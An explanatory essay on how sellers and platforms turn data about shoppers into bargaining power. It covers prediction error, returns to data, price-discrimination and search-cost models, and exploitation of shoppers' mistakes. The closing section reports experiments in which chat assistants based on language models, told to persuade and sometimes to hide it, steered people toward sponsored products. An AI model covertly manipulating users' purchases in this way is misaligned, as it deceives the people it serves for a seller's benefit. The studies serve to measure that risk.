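A shopper still knows things that these records don't contain. She may be buying the coffee machine as a wedding present, or have seen it cheaper in a shop window, or have a shelf only 30 centimetres deep. Several people may share her account. Data from brokers can also be poor. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 ready-made audience groups from 19 data brokers and found they were often inaccurate, though on average they did better than picking people at random.

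Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, set out the usual way of dividing up the error in a prediction:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Variance is error from having too few records, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Bias arises when the model is too simple for the way people behave, and more records of the same kind do not remove it. Noise is whatever the available data cannot predict, such as the purchase of a wedding present. New kinds of data can make some of it predictable, for instance if the shop runs the couple's wedding list.

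A platform can also reduce its prediction errors by changing what people do. If the software predicts that our shopper will buy the fancy machine, putting that machine first makes the prediction more likely to come true. Shmueli and Tafti analyse this possibility mathematically but offer no new evidence that platforms do it. Because it is possible, accurate predictions of what people buy are weak evidence that a company understands what they want.

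A seller's mistakes can harm shoppers. In the pricing example, 120 people lost the chance to buy at 80 because the shop mistook them for keen buyers.

### How much more history helps

In recent measurements, a longer personal history improved predictions, but by less and less. In *PRISM*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a recommendation model at Meta a new kind of record of each user's past encounters with items. The model's prediction error fell by 0.06% with 26 past events per user, 0.13% with 135 and 0.17% with 240. On average, each of the last 105 events reduced the error by about a sixth as much as each of the first 26.

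The percentages are small partly because the model already had its usual information about each user, so they measure only the value of adding another record to that information. At this scale, Wu and colleagues treat any improvement above 0.03% as statistically significant.

Some of the gain from targeting requires no personal history. Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, used records of 10.3 million ad displays in phone apps in an Asian country in 2015. They estimated that choosing ads by context alone, such as the type of app and the time of day, would raise clicks by 20% above the baseline. Adding each person's past behaviour would bring the increase to 30%, and adding location as well would bring it to about 42%. Context therefore accounted for roughly half of the largest gain.

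Location was most useful when the platform knew little else about a person. Once she had seen more than about 25 ads, her past behaviour made her location largely redundant. The steep early gains also suggest why predictions can become less accurate when privacy settings split one long browsing history into several short ones.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), which reports a field experiment on a news site, likewise found that personal data was much more effective than aggregate data, but that its returns diminished quickly. None of these three settings is a shop. A grocery app may record the same person buying milk every week, whereas a furniture shop may serve her only once in five years, so each new piece of data about her may still add a lot.

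### Do large datasets favour large sellers?

A large seller has records of more people than a small one, and often a longer history for each. If 1,000 people who had searched for beans saw each page in the coffee machine test, the difference of 60 in margin per hundred visitors could be luck. A gap that large would turn up about one time in eight even if the two pages were equally profitable. With 10,000 people on each page, luck would be very unlikely to explain it. A shop with a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long to find out, and tastes may change in the meantime.

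In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) looked for the point at which more data stops helping. Abdou trained standard recommendation methods on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 public datasets. Quality usually rose with the amount of data and did not visibly level off, and the largest sample gave the best result in about three-quarters of the comparisons. But the datasets with the weakest improvement included one from Amazon and one from Alibaba's fashion business, so the pattern may be less dependable for shopping than for films.

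The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Returns to Data* (Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues, 2024) studied the profiles that companies build by tracking people across the web. Tracking more users or more sites brought decreasing returns, but adding demographic data improved the profiles considerably. Google, Facebook and Amazon can add such data on a large scale, so smaller firms may fail to catch up even though each extra user is worth less to the largest companies. Similarly, Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz (2018), in *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality*, found that a search engine's results improved with data on earlier searches, and improved much faster when the engine had personal information.

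*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp, 2025) uses a model of how well companies forecast their revenue to identify two forces that help smaller firms. The tenth data point reduces forecast error much more than the millionth, and a large stock of data loses its value faster than a small one. To illustrate the second force, suppose a large shop's squared error in forecasting demand is 1 and a small shop's is 10, and a change in fashion adds 5 to both. The large shop's error rises sixfold, to 6, while the small shop's rises by half, to 15. The large shop still forecasts better, but the small shop's error is now two and a half times as big instead of ten times.

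Smaller gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money to a large seller. An improvement that raises sales by 1% earns a hundred times as much for a shop with a hundred times the sales, while the software may cost about the same to develop.

Sharing data could reduce the advantage. The Technology Policy Institute's *Evidence-Driven Policy Frameworks to Unlock the Power of Data* describes a large field experiment in an online search market, in which a large firm's data created value for smaller firms even when shared in a way that preserved privacy. Small retailers can also buy tools from intermediaries like those in the FTC's study. But their clients often supply their own customer records, in which case a small shop gets the software without a large shop's data.

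## How does data about shoppers become bargaining power?

When a seller posts its terms and a shopper can only accept them or leave, her share of the gain from the sale depends on what she could do instead, such as buy a cheaper model further down the page, go to another shop, or do without. Data gives the seller bargaining power when it reveals how good those alternatives are or helps the seller keep her from the better ones.

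Data about shoppers can give sellers bargaining power even if shoppers never make a mistake. We assume for now that every shopper makes the best choice she can with what she knows, and weighs the effort of searching as she would any other drawback.

### One seller and nine shoppers

In the simplest case, a seller with no rivals offers a product that costs nothing to supply. Of nine interested shoppers, three value the product at 1, three at 2 and three at 3, so if all nine bought it, the total gain would be 18.

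If the seller knows only these numbers and has to charge everyone the same, its best price is 2. Six people buy and the seller earns 12, whereas a price of 1 or 3 would earn 9. The shoppers who value the product at 3 gain 1 each, those who value it at 2 gain nothing, and the other three don't buy. The average profit per shopper is 4/3, and the average consumer surplus is 1/3.

If a seller knew how much each shopper valued the product, it would charge exactly that amount. It would sell to everybody and earn the whole 18, an average of 2 per shopper, and the shoppers would gain nothing.

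Now suppose the seller has only partial information about the shoppers. A data company sorts them into two groups and tells the seller only which group each shopper is in. One group has shoppers with values 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the other has shoppers with values 2, 2 and 3.

In the larger group, a price of 1 attracts six buyers, 2 attracts three and 3 attracts two, so the seller earns 6 at any of these prices and may as well charge 1. In the smaller group its best price is 2, which also earns 6. Total profit is 12, the same as without any data, but all nine shoppers now buy. Together they gain 6, an average of 2/3 each, which is twice what they gained before. The low-value shoppers give the seller a reason to charge 1, and the keen shoppers in their group pay that price too.

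The example relies on the seller choosing the lower price when both prices would earn it the same profit. Moving one keen shopper from the larger group to the smaller one removes the tie, so the seller earns more by charging the low prices. It then earns 13, and the shoppers gain 5.

Grouping the shoppers differently can harm them a great deal. If the data company puts all three of the keenest shoppers with the three who value the product at 1 and one who values it at 2, the seller charges that group 3 and the remaining pair 2. The seller again earns 13, but the shoppers gain nothing and four of them don't buy the product.

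| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit | Shoppers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall numbers | 2 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Everyone's exact value | 1, 2 and 3 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Groups 1,1,1,2,3,3 and 2,2,3 | 1 and 2 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Groups 1,1,1,2,3 and 2,2,3,3 | 1 and 2 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Groups 1,1,1,2,3,3,3 and 2,2 | 3 and 2 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that the gains from trade can be divided in any way within three limits, depending on how data is used to sort shoppers into groups. Shoppers cannot lose from the trade, because they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would by charging everyone the most profitable single price, because it can ignore the data. Their combined gain cannot be more than it would be if everyone who values the product above its production cost bought it.

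An earlier version of the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), gives a method for dividing shoppers into the groups that are best for them. The first group contains everyone with the lowest value, plus the same fraction of shoppers at each higher value, chosen so that the seller would earn the same from charging the group the lowest price as from charging its old single price. The procedure then repeats with the remaining shoppers, starting from the next-lowest value, until it reaches the old price.

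The theorem assumes there is one seller, each shopper wants one unit and knows what it is worth to her, and the data can sort people in any way. Real data sorts them by traits such as location or past purchases, so it may be unable to produce either the most helpful groups or the most harmful ones. When Bergemann and colleagues restrict the sorting to given traits, the range of possible outcomes narrows. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrects a side claim about groups in which the seller picks its price at random, and proposes a new definition to repair it.

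### Who chooses the groups

If the seller could choose what to learn, it would choose everyone's exact value and earn 18. A company that sells data to sellers has much the same preference, since it can charge sellers more for data that earns them more. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an internet company could instead give sellers the data for free, sorted to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators or for the sake of its long-term business.

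In the grouping that is best for shoppers, two of the three people who value the product at 3 pay 1, and the third, chosen at random, pays 2. Each would prefer to be in the cheaper group, so shoppers would have a reason to hide how much they value the product even from a company that was trying to help them.

Who benefits from data therefore depends as much on who controls it, and for what purpose, as on how much of it there is. In both of the last two rows of the table, the seller knows which of two groups each shopper belongs to and earns 13, but shoppers gain 5 in one case and nothing in the other.

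When a seller can adjust its products as well as its prices, there are also fewer ways of grouping shoppers that benefit them. *Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2024) models a seller that offers each group its own menu of basic and better versions. A keen shopper gains because she could always settle for the basic version, so the seller has a reason to keep that version poor. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, every grouping harms shoppers overall if the price sensitivity of demand is above a threshold that depends on the seller's costs. Below that threshold, some groupings help them.

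Data also has a limited effect on profit in many markets. *Third Degree Price Discrimination versus Uniform Pricing* proves that, in a broad class of cases, a seller can earn at least half as much profit by charging everyone the same price as by charging each group its best price, however many groups there are. This requires that the amounts shoppers are willing to pay span the same range in every group and that profit is a concave function of price, meaning that its curve never bends upwards. Without these conditions, a single price can earn far less.

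### The same prices on a different page

Now suppose a shop charges everyone the same prices and can choose only which product each shopper sees first. It sells a basic product for 10, with a margin of 2, and a premium one for 15, with a margin of 6. Shoppers would pay up to 5 to avoid the effort of finding the product that isn't shown first.

Shopper A values the basic product at 14 and the premium one at 16, so she gains 4 from the basic and 1 from the premium. Shopper B values them at 14 and 12, so he also gains 4 from the basic but would lose 3 on the premium.

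If the page shows both shoppers the basic product first, both buy it. The shop earns 4 and the shoppers together gain 8. If it shows them the premium product first, A buys it, because searching for the basic one would give her 4 − 5 = −1. B does not want the premium product, and searching would also give him −1, so he leaves without buying. The shop earns 6 and the shoppers together gain 1.

With data, the shop can show A the premium product and B the basic one.

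| First on the page | A buys | B buys | Shop's margin | Shoppers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic for both | Basic | Basic | 4 | 8 |
| Premium for both | Premium | Nothing | 6 | 1 |
| Premium for A, basic for B | Premium | Basic | 8 | 5 |

The shop earns more from the personal pages than from either common page. With personal pages, shoppers lose 3 compared with the common page that puts the basic product first, but gain 4 compared with the one that puts the premium product first. Whether personalisation helps or harms shoppers therefore depends on which page they would have seen without it.

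A shop without data would probably show everyone whichever page earns more. Putting the premium product first earns 6 from every shopper like A and nothing from those like B, while putting the basic one first earns 2 from everyone. The premium page is therefore more profitable if more than a third of shoppers are like A. In that case, personalisation leaves A no worse off and gives B a product he would otherwise have missed. If fewer than a third are like A, the shop would otherwise have put the basic product first for everyone, so personalisation leaves A 3 worse off and makes no difference to B.

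As with personal prices, a good guess about the shopper is enough. The shop earns the most per visit by showing the premium product first to anyone with more than a one in three chance of being like A. That includes visitors with a 40% chance, most of whom are like B and leave without buying anything.

As with the fancy coffee machine, the shop's power over A comes from the search cost. Nobody has deceived her, and she may know that the basic product is there and that she would like it better. She would look for it if finding it took an effort of less than 3, the difference between her two gains.

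### Selling access to well-matched shoppers

A platform has data about shoppers even when third-party sellers set the prices. In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, Bergemann and Bonatti (2024) study how the platform can earn money from that data. In their model, the platform knows what every seller's products are worth to each shopper, while the shopper has only a rough idea. The platform shows her one sponsored product, from the seller that suits her best, and charges each seller a fixed fee to take part.

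Shoppers understand this arrangement, so they conclude that the advertised seller is their best match and don't visit another if doing so takes any effort. A seller that refuses to pay the fee loses every shopper on the platform, including those who would have liked its products best. The platform can therefore charge high fees.

The shopper's one remaining alternative is to use the platform as a showroom and then buy from the advertised seller's own website. To keep her on the platform, the seller has to offer her at least as good a deal there. If it makes its own website less attractive, it can keep her with a less generous offer.

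The simplest version of the model has one seller and two kinds of shopper. Suppose they are equally common, and that one kind values each unit of quality at 2 and the other, keener kind at 3. Supplying quality q costs the seller q²/2. Its website sells a basic version for 2q, the most that the less keen shoppers would pay. A keen shopper could buy it too and gain 3q − 2q = q. The seller must therefore leave her a gain of at least q on anything better it hopes to sell her, on the website or on the platform. If a fraction λ of shoppers use the platform, the most profitable quality for the basic version is

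q = 2 − 1/(1 − λ)

or zero where this is negative. With no platform, q is 1, and so is the keen shopper's gain. When a third of shoppers use the platform, both fall to 0.5. Once half of them do, the seller drops the basic version from its website, and keen shoppers gain nothing anywhere, even if they have never used the platform.

The full model, with many sellers, has the same tendency. As the platform grows, shoppers with any given taste gain the same or less, and their gains disappear as everyone moves onto it. At any given moment, the average shopper still does better on the platform than off it, because it finds her a better match. Each person therefore has a good reason to join, even though a larger platform means a worse deal from every seller.

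Unlike in shopper A's case, the platform here always shows the right product. Bergemann and Bonatti prove that the platform earns the most by matching shoppers and products honestly, because sellers can then extract more from each sale and the platform can charge them for the opportunity. Shoppers can therefore see perfectly relevant products and still get only a small share of the value from each sale.

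In the model, the effect of information also depends on who receives it. If shoppers on the platform already knew how much they would like every seller's products, perhaps from reviews, they would see the same products and prices as before, but sellers would pay lower fees. The platform thus earns money at the sellers' expense by knowing more than shoppers do. If the platform also showed shoppers the prices that all sellers charge on their own websites, sellers would have to compete, and shoppers would gain.

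Limiting what sellers learn about each shopper can also help. Suppose the platform tells sellers only how a group of shoppers ranks them, not how much any one person would pay. The platform can still match people well, but each shopper keeps some of her information rent. Bergemann and Bonatti find that this leaves shoppers better off if high values are sufficiently more common among the platform's well-matched shoppers than among those elsewhere. Both this policy and the display of rival prices reduce the fees the platform can charge, so it has little reason to adopt either voluntarily.

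These results apply to a single platform with equally good sellers and fixed advertising fees. If the platform charges commissions, sellers want some of their keenest customers to buy from the sellers' own websites, where they pay no commission. The platform may respond by forbidding sellers to charge less elsewhere.

### Whichever side is scarce

Sellers can capture the benefit of a good recommendation even if they learn nothing about individual shoppers and charge everyone the same. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, model a market in which each seller has one item. An item's worth to a shopper is

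(1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

Shoppers all agree on a product's quality, but its fit varies from person to person. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much tastes differ. A public ranking reveals quality, and personalised recommendations reveal both quality and fit. Sellers set their prices first, then shoppers arrive one at a time and choose from what is left.

The table gives the results for a large market when quality and fit count equally (ρ = 0.5) and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gains are averaged across shoppers and revenues across sellers.

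| | No information | Public ranking | Personalised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shoppers than items: shopper's gain | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| More shoppers than items: seller's revenue | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.75 |
| 80 shoppers per 100 items: shopper's gain | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 80 shoppers per 100 items: seller's revenue | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When there are fewer items than shoppers, every seller can expect to sell, so once shoppers can find the item that fits them best, sellers raise their prices by nearly the full value of the better fit. The same happens when the numbers are equal. When there are more items than shoppers, a seller that raised its price this much would risk selling nothing, so shoppers keep the whole benefit.

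A public ranking can even hurt shoppers in a market with too many items. When shoppers can't tell sellers apart, the sellers compete the price down to zero, but a ranking lets the better sellers charge more. In the model, this lowers shoppers' average gain whenever the number of shoppers is more than about half the number of items.

The first half of the table is closer to the market for beach houses in August, and the second half to the market for phone cases. The comparison is loose because each seller in the model has only one item, whereas a phone-case seller has thousands of identical cases. The figures for personalised recommendations also come from approximate equilibria, in which no seller could gain more than a little by changing its price.

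### When rivals have the data too

The nine shoppers had only one seller. With two, data can work in shoppers' favour, because each seller can use it to compete for the other's customers. Thisse and Vives showed this with a 1988 model, which *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) describes and extends.

In a simple model, a street one unit long has a shop at each end and shoppers spread evenly along it. A shopper's distance from a shop represents how poorly its product suits her. She values each product at some large number minus her distance from the shop that sells it, and supplying the product costs nothing. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both charge 1.

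If both shops know where every shopper stands, they compete for each shopper separately. The shop further from her is willing to cut its price to zero. The nearer shop wins by charging the difference between what buying from each shop is worth to her, which is 1 − 2x for a shopper at distance x from it. A shopper at distance 0.1 pays 0.8, and one at 0.4 pays 0.2. Nobody pays more than before, and the average price falls from 1 to 0.5, which halves the shops' profits.

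The result that everyone pays less depends on shoppers being spread evenly. If they instead cluster around the middle, with their number rising steadily from zero at each end, more of them are nearly indifferent between the shops. Competition is therefore already stronger, and the single price is 0.5. The personal price at each spot is the same as before. Personal pricing lowers the average price to 1/3, but the quarter of shoppers nearest the ends, who have the strongest preferences, now pay more than 0.5.

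Rhodes and Zhou then consider the case where some people would rather buy nothing. Under personal prices, a shopper's gain is what her second-favourite product is worth to her minus what it costs to supply. Suppose she values two products at 10 and 7, and each costs 2 to supply. The second seller would cut its price to 2, leaving her a gain of 5. Her favourite seller has to match that gain, so it can charge her at most 5. If the cost rises to 8, the second seller drops out, and her favourite seller charges 10, which leaves her no gain.

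Personal prices help shoppers overall when nearly everyone would buy at a single price, and harm them when many people would buy nothing at that price. The benefit also requires a condition on the distribution of tastes, which implies that shoppers with weak preferences outnumber those with strong ones. High costs make harm more likely, and a large number of sellers makes it less likely.

CCIA, a technology-industry lobby group, applies the favourable case to groceries because nearly everyone buys them. However, every shopper in the model has at least two sellers to choose from. A household with only one supermarket within reach is in the position of the nine shoppers, even though it buys groceries as regularly as anyone.

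The favourable case also assumes that all the sellers have the data. If only some do, shoppers can be worse off than if all or none had it. As the previous section described, large sellers tend to have more data than small ones. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that requiring a well-informed seller to share its data, or stopping it from personalising prices, may sometimes help shoppers.

These models are about prices, and competition between pages may well be weaker. If another shop showed shopper A the basic product first, she would go there as long as the switch cost her less than 3. The original shop would then have to put the basic product first for her too. But she has to know about the other page, and a shop can advertise a low price more easily than a helpful order of products.

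### When sellers compete for the top of the page

A platform can reward merchants for low prices by displaying them more prominently. On Amazon, several merchants often sell the same product, and the page puts one of them in the Buy Box, next to the buttons for buying. The shopper has to scroll down and click a link to see the others. Amazon does not disclose how it chooses that merchant, though price is generally thought to matter.

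*Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (Friedler, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model based on this arrangement. In the model, equally good sellers post prices that everyone can see, but a buyer must make some effort, such as checking delivery and returns, to find out exactly what each offer is worth to her.

If every offer takes the same effort to check, a shopper starts with the cheapest and stops when she finds one she likes well enough. Each seller therefore wants to slightly undercut the others, so the model has no stable price. Giving the Buy Box to the cheapest seller strengthens that incentive, and prices still do not settle.

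Prices can settle if the platform sets a price threshold and picks the Buy Box seller at random from those that charge less. Sellers below the threshold then can't improve their chances by undercutting each other, and a seller that goes above it loses its chance of being picked. When it is harder for shoppers to check the sellers outside the Buy Box, being picked is worth more, so the platform can sustain a lower price.

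Search costs can therefore help shoppers here, although they allowed the shop to steer shopper A. For many of the distributions of buyers' values that Friedler and colleagues tried, consumer surplus mostly rose as checking the other sellers became harder, because prices fell enough to outweigh the extra effort. The highest search cost was not always best for buyers, and the total gain to buyers and sellers always fell as searching became harder.

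The difference is who sets the prices and how the platform uses its power. Shopper A faced fixed prices and a shop that kept the whole margin. In the Buy Box model, independent sellers can cut their prices to win a better place, and buyers benefit if the platform sets its threshold to keep prices low. The model also assumes that a buyer's most and least favourable valuations of an offer are not too far apart, and that price alone decides which seller wins.

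A platform that shares in its sellers' profits may prefer higher prices. *Searching for Results* (Charlson, 2020) models a monopoly platform that decides how many sellers each buyer sees. Showing buyers more sellers leads to more sales but also makes the sellers compete harder. The most profitable design limits the number and keeps it about the same for every buyer, even though buyers would be best off seeing every seller.

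Charlson cites evidence that shoppers see only a small part of what is on offer. On a German price-comparison site, 99.9% of potential television buyers saw only 16 of the 1,124 sets available. This fits the model but does not show that the site was trying to keep prices up, since people may just have stopped scrolling.

In Charlson's model, as in the Buy Box model, prominence lowers prices. A seller that many buyers see faces more competitors and charges less, and its rivals have to cut their prices too. A platform that wants low prices can therefore make sellers compete for the top place, while one that profits from high prices has a reason not to make any one of several equally good sellers stand out.

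## When does it pay to exploit a shopper's mistakes?

So far, we have assumed that shoppers make the best choice they can with what they know. Real shoppers also misjudge products. They buy a printer without thinking about the price of ink, or a gym membership expecting to go more often than they will.

Suppose two people would each pay up to 100 for the plain coffee machine, which sells for 80. The first will use it every day, and it is worth 100 to her, so she gains 20 by buying it. The second wrongly expects to give up café coffee, and the machine is worth only 60 to him, so he loses 20. Economists usually measure consumer surplus as willingness to pay minus price, which gives a gain of 20 for each of them.

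*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) distinguishes between using data to find people who want a product and using it to find people who misjudge it. The first often benefits buyers. The second leads them to buy things of little value to them or to pay too much. A seller can exploit these mistakes without intending to. Software that learns from purchases will target both the person who will use a coffee machine and the person who will leave it in a cupboard, because their purchases look the same in the sales records.

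The legal scholar Ryan Calo had raised a similar concern in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He argued that a firm that records and designs each step of an online purchase can learn how and when a particular person chooses badly, whereas older marketing relied on weaknesses that most people share. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, credits Calo with raising the concern and complains that later work on targeted advertising has mostly dealt with privacy and discrimination instead.

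It can be hard to tell whether a firm's targeting exploits shoppers' mistakes. Zard describes how the US chain Target studied the purchases of customers who had said they were pregnant, used the pattern to predict which other customers were pregnant, and sent them booklets about nappies. Many people find this intrusive, but expectant parents do need nappies. The targeting exploits a mistake only if the customer misjudges what it leads her to buy.

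### Products that look better than they are

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues work out when a platform profits from a shopper's misjudgements. They set out the mathematics in an earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023).

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good (worth 1 to her) or bad (worth 0), and she learns which by using it. A good product never disappoints her, while an ordinary bad one eventually does, at a rate γ. Some bad products are glossy, meaning that something, such as an attractive design or a cost that arrives later, hides their faults for a while. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. After that, the product disappoints her at rate γ, like any other bad product.

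The user knows that some products are glossy, though not which. Each day without a disappointment makes her more confident. If µ is her estimate of the chance that the product is good, and λ is the chance that it is still glossy if it is bad, her estimate rises at the rate

dµ/dt = µ(1 − µ)(1 − λ)γ

The last two terms give the rate at which a bad product would be showing its faults by now. When gloss is common, λ is high, and the shopper learns little from a month without trouble. The platform charges µ, the most she would pay, so it earns more as her confidence grows.

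Before the platform has data on gloss, it offers the shopper the product she rates highest, keeps offering it until she finds a fault, and then moves to the next. The price equals her estimate, and her estimates are right on average, so her gains and losses cancel out.

Once the platform has data on similar customers, it can predict which products are glossy for a shopper. Since only bad products are glossy, it knows that these are bad. The shopper's only mistake in the model is not realising that the platform has learned this, so she infers nothing about a product's quality from the platform's decision to offer it.

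In a simplified example, a shopper chooses between two face creams, A and B, and buys one a month for two months. A good cream is worth 100 a month to her and a bad one nothing. She gives each cream a 50% chance of being good. Only bad creams are glossy, and she knows that half of all bad creams are. An ordinary bad cream visibly fails within a month. The platform has learned that B is glossy and A is not, so B is certainly bad and A has a two-thirds chance of being good.

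Suppose first that gloss lasts through both months. If the platform starts with B, the shopper pays 50, notices nothing wrong, raises her estimate to two-thirds and pays 67 for the second month, so the platform earns 117. If it starts with A, she pays 50 and then, two times out of three, 67. Otherwise A fails, and the platform has to switch her to B at 50. It earns 111 on average. B is more profitable because it is certain not to disappoint her before she pays for the second month.

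Now suppose the gloss fades within the first month. Every bad cream then fails in that month, so the shopper will pay the full 100 for a second month of any cream that passes. The platform earns 133 on average by starting with A, but only 100 by starting with B, because B fails and she then tries A at 50.

| How long gloss lasts | First cream offered | Platform earns | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
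| Both months | A | 111 | 22 |
| Both months | B | 117 | −117 |
| Less than a month | A | 133 | 0 |
| Less than a month | B | 100 | −33 |

A platform that couldn't tell the creams apart might pick one at random. Compared with a random pick, the platform's knowledge leaves her 69 worse off when gloss lasts and 17 better off when gloss fades quickly.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same pattern for their full model. The platform's data benefits both sides if gloss fades fast enough. When gloss lasts long enough, the platform gains, the user loses, and their combined gain falls. The platform will then offer a glossy product even if the user rates it slightly below another one. In the example, starting with B would still be more profitable if she gave it only a 48% chance of being good.

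More choice can make this worse. A quarter of all creams in the example are glossy, so a platform has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy cream to offer if it has two creams, and a 94% chance if it has ten. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if gloss lasts and the shopper rates the products about equally, adding a product to a large enough range raises the platform's profit and lowers her welfare. The extra product can hurt her because the platform picks the option for her, whereas a shopper who chooses for herself can ignore it.

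### Recommending a product to people it does not suit

A shop can profit from bad recommendations even when shoppers know exactly how often it makes them. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, model a firm that sells to "flexible" buyers, who all value its product equally, and "picky" buyers, who like it either a lot or hardly at all. Picky buyers can't tell which until they have bought the product, but the firm can tell from its data.

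Suppose a running shoe costs the shop 70. Of 100 shoppers, 70 are flexible and value it at 90. The other 30 are picky. The shoe suits 15 of them, who would value it at 110, and doesn't suit the other 15, who would value it at 30. Everyone pays the same price.

If the shop recommends the shoe only to the picky shoppers it suits and charges 90, it sells 85 pairs, 15 to picky buyers and 70 to flexible ones, and earns 1,700. The picky buyers gain 20 each. The shop can't take that gain by raising the price, because it would lose the flexible buyers.

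The shop can take the gain by making its recommendations less reliable. Suppose it also recommends the shoe to five of the picky shoppers whom the shoe doesn't suit. A picky shopper who receives a recommendation now has a three in four chance of a shoe worth 110 to her and a one in four chance of one worth 30. The average is 90, so she still buys. The shop sells 90 pairs and earns 1,800. The five badly matched buyers lose 60 each, which cancels the 300 that the other picky buyers gain.

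Misleading recommendations are profitable only if there are enough flexible buyers to be worth keeping, which in this example means that picky shoppers make up less than three-quarters of the total. If their share is higher, the shop earns more by charging 110 and recommending the shoe honestly. It would also recommend honestly if it could charge the two groups different prices, because it could then take the whole gain through the price. By this logic, a ban on personalised prices could give a seller a reason to mislead people with its recommendations.

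Requiring honest recommendations doesn't always help either. If between two-thirds and three-quarters of the shoppers were picky, a shop that had to be honest would raise its price to 110, and the flexible shoppers wouldn't buy. Peitz and Sobolev find that requiring honesty can also backfire when a platform makes the recommendations and a third-party seller sets the price.

The shoppers in this model aren't fooled on average, because they can see the shop's policy and allow for it. Real shops rarely publish how often they recommend things to the wrong people. If shoppers trusted the recommendations completely, the shop in the model would recommend the shoe to all 30 picky shoppers.

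### Evidence from credit cards

The older evidence that firms target mistakes comes from financial products. In *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar studied credit card offers to US consumers. Less-educated people received offers with lower introductory interest rates but higher fees for paying late or exceeding the limit. The low introductory rate makes the card look cheap until the fees arrive. Issuers relied much less on such fees for cards that earned air miles, which went mainly to the most educated people.

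More generous unemployment insurance makes customers less likely to default if they lose their jobs. Ru and Schoar found that when US states made this insurance more generous, card companies relied more on late and hidden fees. This suggests that the companies weren't simply charging riskier customers more. It fits a strategy of earning money from people who overlook fees but can afford to pay them. However, the study observed only the offers, not what recipients understood.

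*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which insurance agents on commission recommended unsuitable policies that were worse in every respect than an available alternative. A 2019 study found that securities brokers on commission made the same kind of sale.

The evidence is much thinner for shop pages. An outsider would need to know which products the software showed each shopper, what it predicted about them and how the products turned out. Acemoglu and colleagues call for empirical work to establish how common the kind of manipulation they describe is.

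### Assistants that persuade

In the models above, the seller chooses what to offer but can't persuade the shopper to value it more. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, study a seller that can. In their example, people value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a single seller would charge 0.50 without advertising. Advertising that raises everyone's willingness to pay by the same amount lifts the most profitable price to about 0.57. If the seller can choose how much to raise each person's willingness to pay, that price rises to about 0.82.

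The seller targets shoppers who would otherwise not quite pay that price, and raises what each is willing to pay to exactly that level. The keenest shoppers pay more, and the persuaded ones buy something they would originally have thought too expensive. Whether the persuaded shoppers are worse off depends on whether persuasion made them enjoy the product more or only expect more of it. Dai and Koh analyse both possibilities, and also show that someone who wanted to help shoppers could use the same power to lower the price to about 0.27.

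A chat assistant brings a seller closer to this power than a ranked list does, because it can ask a shopper what she cares about and answer her doubts. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which people made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4. By the paper's estimate, about 36% of them would have chosen the other product if the assistant had promoted that one.

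*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic experiment, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant based on one of five language models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

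| What the reader used | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The instruction to persuade made nearly all the difference to whether shoppers chose a sponsored book. Moving from a search page to a chat had no significant effect by itself, and neither did the labels. The assistants praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of shoppers choosing one were warnings about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. The study did not assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the choices.

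The experiment shows that an assistant can influence what people buy, but not that it harmed the readers. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. Readers in every group were also about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

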